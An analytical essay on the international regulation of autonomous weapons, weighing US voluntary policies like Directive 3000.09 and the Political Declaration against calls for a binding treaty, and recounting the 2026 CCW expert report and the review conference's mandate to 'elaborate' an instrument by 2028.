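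The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported that summit's "call to action", which contained few commitments. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more practical "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Trump administration's general dislike of AI rules may explain the American decision better than anything in the text. The summits were meant to build agreement among militaries, but they have lost the support of the two most important ones.

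### Voluntary rules as a first step

Supporters of voluntary rules think governments agree to binding limits only after they share a vocabulary for the weapons and have tried the limits at home. They also doubt that a treaty is worth much without the states that build the weapons. Singapore made this point at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, its delegate called a binding instrument the "gold standard" for many states but said that a premature one would not deserve the name.

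Landmines are an encouraging precedent because national restraint helped bring about a binding treaty. In 1992 the United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines for a year. Other governments adopted their own moratoria, and in December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, although the United States never joined.

The American export moratorium forbade a specific act, so other governments could copy it and check whether the United States complied. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve any autonomous weapon, and the Political Declaration mostly describes good management. A government can copy both and still field any weapon it wants. If voluntary policies lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons, it will have to be mainly by spreading concepts, because the policies contain few prohibitions.

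### Norms made by practice

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that diplomats are not the only people who make norms. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they criticise theories in which states first deliberate about what is right and then act on it. Applied to weapons, their argument goes roughly as follows:

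1. Militaries design, buy and operate weapons in which software does part of the targeting.
2. Crews and engineers develop routines for working with the software, such as approving a radar track within seconds.
3. The routines come to seem normal and efficient. Bode and Huelss call the standards that result "procedural norms".
4. These standards can contradict a more fundamental norm, such as the belief that people should decide who is killed, without any government announcing a change of policy.

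Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, traces how decades of automation in air defence left operators with a small part in individual decisions to fire, and how militaries came to accept that part as sufficient. If Bode and Huelss are right, the wording of Directive 3000.09 matters less than what officials approve under it, and a late treaty may only record what armies already do.

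This claim concerns what people come to regard as appropriate, not law. Crews' habits alone cannot create customary international law, which also requires states to believe that the law obliges or permits them to act as they do. Practice can also fail to spread. Navies have used automatic guns for decades, yet most governments have not concluded that drones should be allowed to hunt people. Most treaty proposals would, however, leave the guns in service. Bode and Huelss would expect this, though a simpler explanation is that shooting down a missile is easier to justify than killing a person.

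Their argument gained some support in November 2026. In a paper for the review conference, the United States cited states' existing uses of autonomy in weapons as evidence that autonomy can strengthen compliance with the law and reduce risks to civilians, according to a *Newsweek* report relayed by the Bulgarian site Actualno. In September, the United States had proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice to "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". India made a similar proposal. It is legitimate to ask what armies do before writing rules for them, but this approach would give the most influence over the rules to the armies that have used autonomy the most.

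### Does a promise of review make a weapon respectable?

In 2021 Human Rights Watch criticised proposals for voluntary measures at the CCW, saying they would "pave the way" for widespread development and use of autonomous weapons. When the Political Declaration appeared, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions (*USA announces feeble Political Declaration*). The coalition objected that the declaration permits autonomous weapons without saying which ones are unacceptable.

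Critics accuse governments of turning promises about procedure into permission for autonomous weapons. In their account, a government announces that senior officials will review each weapon and that people and machines will work as a team, and the public takes this as a limit. A weapon that passes the review then looks approved, even if nobody outside the ministry knows what the reviewers asked. Diplomats can also tell other states that a treaty is unnecessary because responsible governments already have safeguards. The language of teaming is particularly useful for this purpose because "teammate" is a reassuring word for a drone whose software may one day choose its own targets. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting* (2024) rejected measures short of a treaty, declaring that the time for principles, declarations and codes of conduct had passed.

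The United States has offered voluntary rules as a replacement for binding ones since at least December 2021, when it proposed a non-binding "code of conduct" at the CCW (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021), but few states were interested.

The claim that voluntary policies cause opposition to a treaty is harder to support. Russia has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09, and it opposes new prohibitions at least as firmly as the United States does. Without the directive, the United States would probably still oppose a treaty for the same military reasons, and it would have fewer rules at home. Voluntary commitments also don't seem to satisfy governments that want binding rules. Austria endorsed the Political Declaration and led one of its working groups, yet it is among the most persistent advocates of a treaty. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted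 40 countries that had called for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument. The two counts may use different criteria, but only a very large difference in criteria could hide a decline in support.

The promise of review may do more harm at home, where it can persuade legislators that reviewers are already rejecting weapons. Publishing the reviewers' decisions would remedy this. Abolishing the review would not, and it would remove the only point at which someone might reject a weapon.

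### What the experts agreed in September

Early on September 5, 2026, the CCW's expert group finished three years of work by adopting a report containing "elements" of a possible instrument. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters the day before, quoted diplomats who feared that American and Russian opposition would block the text.

The elements include a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that he read the description as depending on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. On his reading, a weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a specific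 group of targets determined by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation. It is covered if people give it only a class of targets and it works out which objects to attack.

The Pentagon draws almost exactly the same distinction between a formation and a class. So a concept from American policy has become common ground among 128 states, or at least their position and the Pentagon's have converged. This is the best evidence for voluntary policies. The chair's reading is stricter than the directive in one respect, because it depends on capability instead of intention. A contractor could not escape it by understating a drone's purpose. But it does not settle the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

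The report also affirms that complying with the law of armed conflict requires "control and human judgment". Most campaigners want the word "control", while the Pentagon prefers "judgment". The report uses both without specifying how much of either is enough. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. Italy noted that people may exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". An officer who draws a boundary around a valley and launches a swarm could probably claim to have exercised both indirectly.

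According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Red Cross regretted that two widely supported prohibitions were dropped, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Norway regretted the absence of a rule requiring a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

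Some of the deleted provisions are already American policy. Directive 3000.09 applies from the design stage onwards, and the AI principles it incorporates call for systems that are traceable and reliable. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text as a whole, so the United States may not have requested those particular deletions. It still joined a consensus on a text that requires less than its own rules. A government may be willing to impose a requirement on its own engineers, under a policy it can rewrite, but unwilling to owe the same obligation to other countries. If so, a government with a strict national policy will not necessarily support strict international rules.

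It is hard to draft a text without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week of drafting, records the chair explaining why he removed an entire paragraph. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. If drafters postpone the question of legal force, they may therefore have to leave out a rule that everyone is already bound to follow.

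### What each side wanted in November

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. In September the American delegation had praised the agreed description, which it said had "long eluded us", and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialist subgroups. By November it was proposing that the expert group spend five years on a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing humanitarian law already applied to the weapons, that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it.

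These are respectable arguments, but the State Department gave a different one in 2023, when it said it was "not the right time" to negotiate because states still had basic disagreements. The expert group has since resolved some of those disagreements. If the objection is that existing law is sufficient and non-binding rules are better, further agreement among experts will not remove it.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that there were no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He said that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

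The European Union's position was closer to the campaigners' but left room for compromise. The EEAS's *EU Statement* to a General Assembly committee insisted on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and called for prohibiting some weapons and regulating others. The Red Cross told the September meeting that the expert group's mandate was finished and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

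| Participant | What it wanted next | What limits it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five years of work on a non-binding instrument | Guidance on applying existing law, with no new prohibitions |
| Russia | More discussion in the expert group | None beyond existing law; each state chooses its form of control |
| European Union | "Concrete results by the end of 2026" | Prohibition of some weapons and regulation of others |
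| Red Cross | Immediate negotiations on a binding protocol | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people; restrictions on the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding protocol negotiated within a year | Prohibition of some weapons and regulation of others |

The campaigners had the support of most states. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument, up from 156 a year earlier, according to a Red Cross statement to the conference quoted by Anews for the October figure. Voting for a resolution obliges nobody to do anything, so a better measure of commitment is the 76 states that had said by September that they were ready to begin negotiations. Seventy of them were members of the CCW, or 55 percent of its membership, but the CCW needs all 128 members to agree.

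### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate. Talks on the last night ran until nearly 5 a.m. on November 21. According to a *Guardian* account relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept.

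Accounts differ on whether France and Germany support a binding law. Antena 3 lists them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, as opponents. IBTimes UK puts both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such a law. France's own statement in September falls between these accounts. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for whatever could win consensus.

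The conference agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. In WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

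In 2021, the previous review conference told the experts to "elaborate" only "possible measures". Five years later, their task is to elaborate an instrument, which is a document that states can sign. That is real progress, but at this pace the negotiations will move more slowly than drone development.

The outcome does not confirm either theory about voluntary policies. American concepts helped produce a shared description of the weapons, and American diplomats used the preference for voluntary rules to resist a treaty. But Russia alone could have blocked a negotiating mandate even if the United States had supported one, so the result is weak evidence of how much the American position mattered. A clearer test would come if Russia dropped its objection, because the United States would then have to decide whether to accept its own standard of human judgment as binding.

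### Two more years, or another forum

A negotiating mandate that doesn't require a binding agreement can still produce one. In 2002 the CCW's members asked an expert group to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, without specifying that it must be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. The major military powers were willing to accept that protocol, but they are not currently willing to accept a binding one on autonomous weapons.

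States frustrated by the delay could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch recommended this course after the failure of 2021. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records Panama's complaint in September that consensus was being used as a veto. South Africa also wants negotiations but warned that moving them out of the CCW would deepen divisions.

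A treaty without the United States, Russia or China would bind few of the armies closest to fielding the weapons. It could still restrain its members, discourage their companies and investors from developing or funding the weapons, and give critics elsewhere a standard to cite. It would do less to restrain governments that hold back only if their rivals do. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2025 all five gave notice that they were leaving because of the military threat from Russia, which had never joined. Having to pass legislation and wait six months made the treaty harder to abandon than a ministerial statement would have been, but it did not keep them in.

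Until 2028, national policies can contribute most by providing information. The United States has offered to exchange practices with other states, and it could start by describing a weapon its officials approved, one they sent back, and the level of human judgment they required in each case. These examples would give other governments something more specific than the word "appropriate" to accept, reject or write into a rule.
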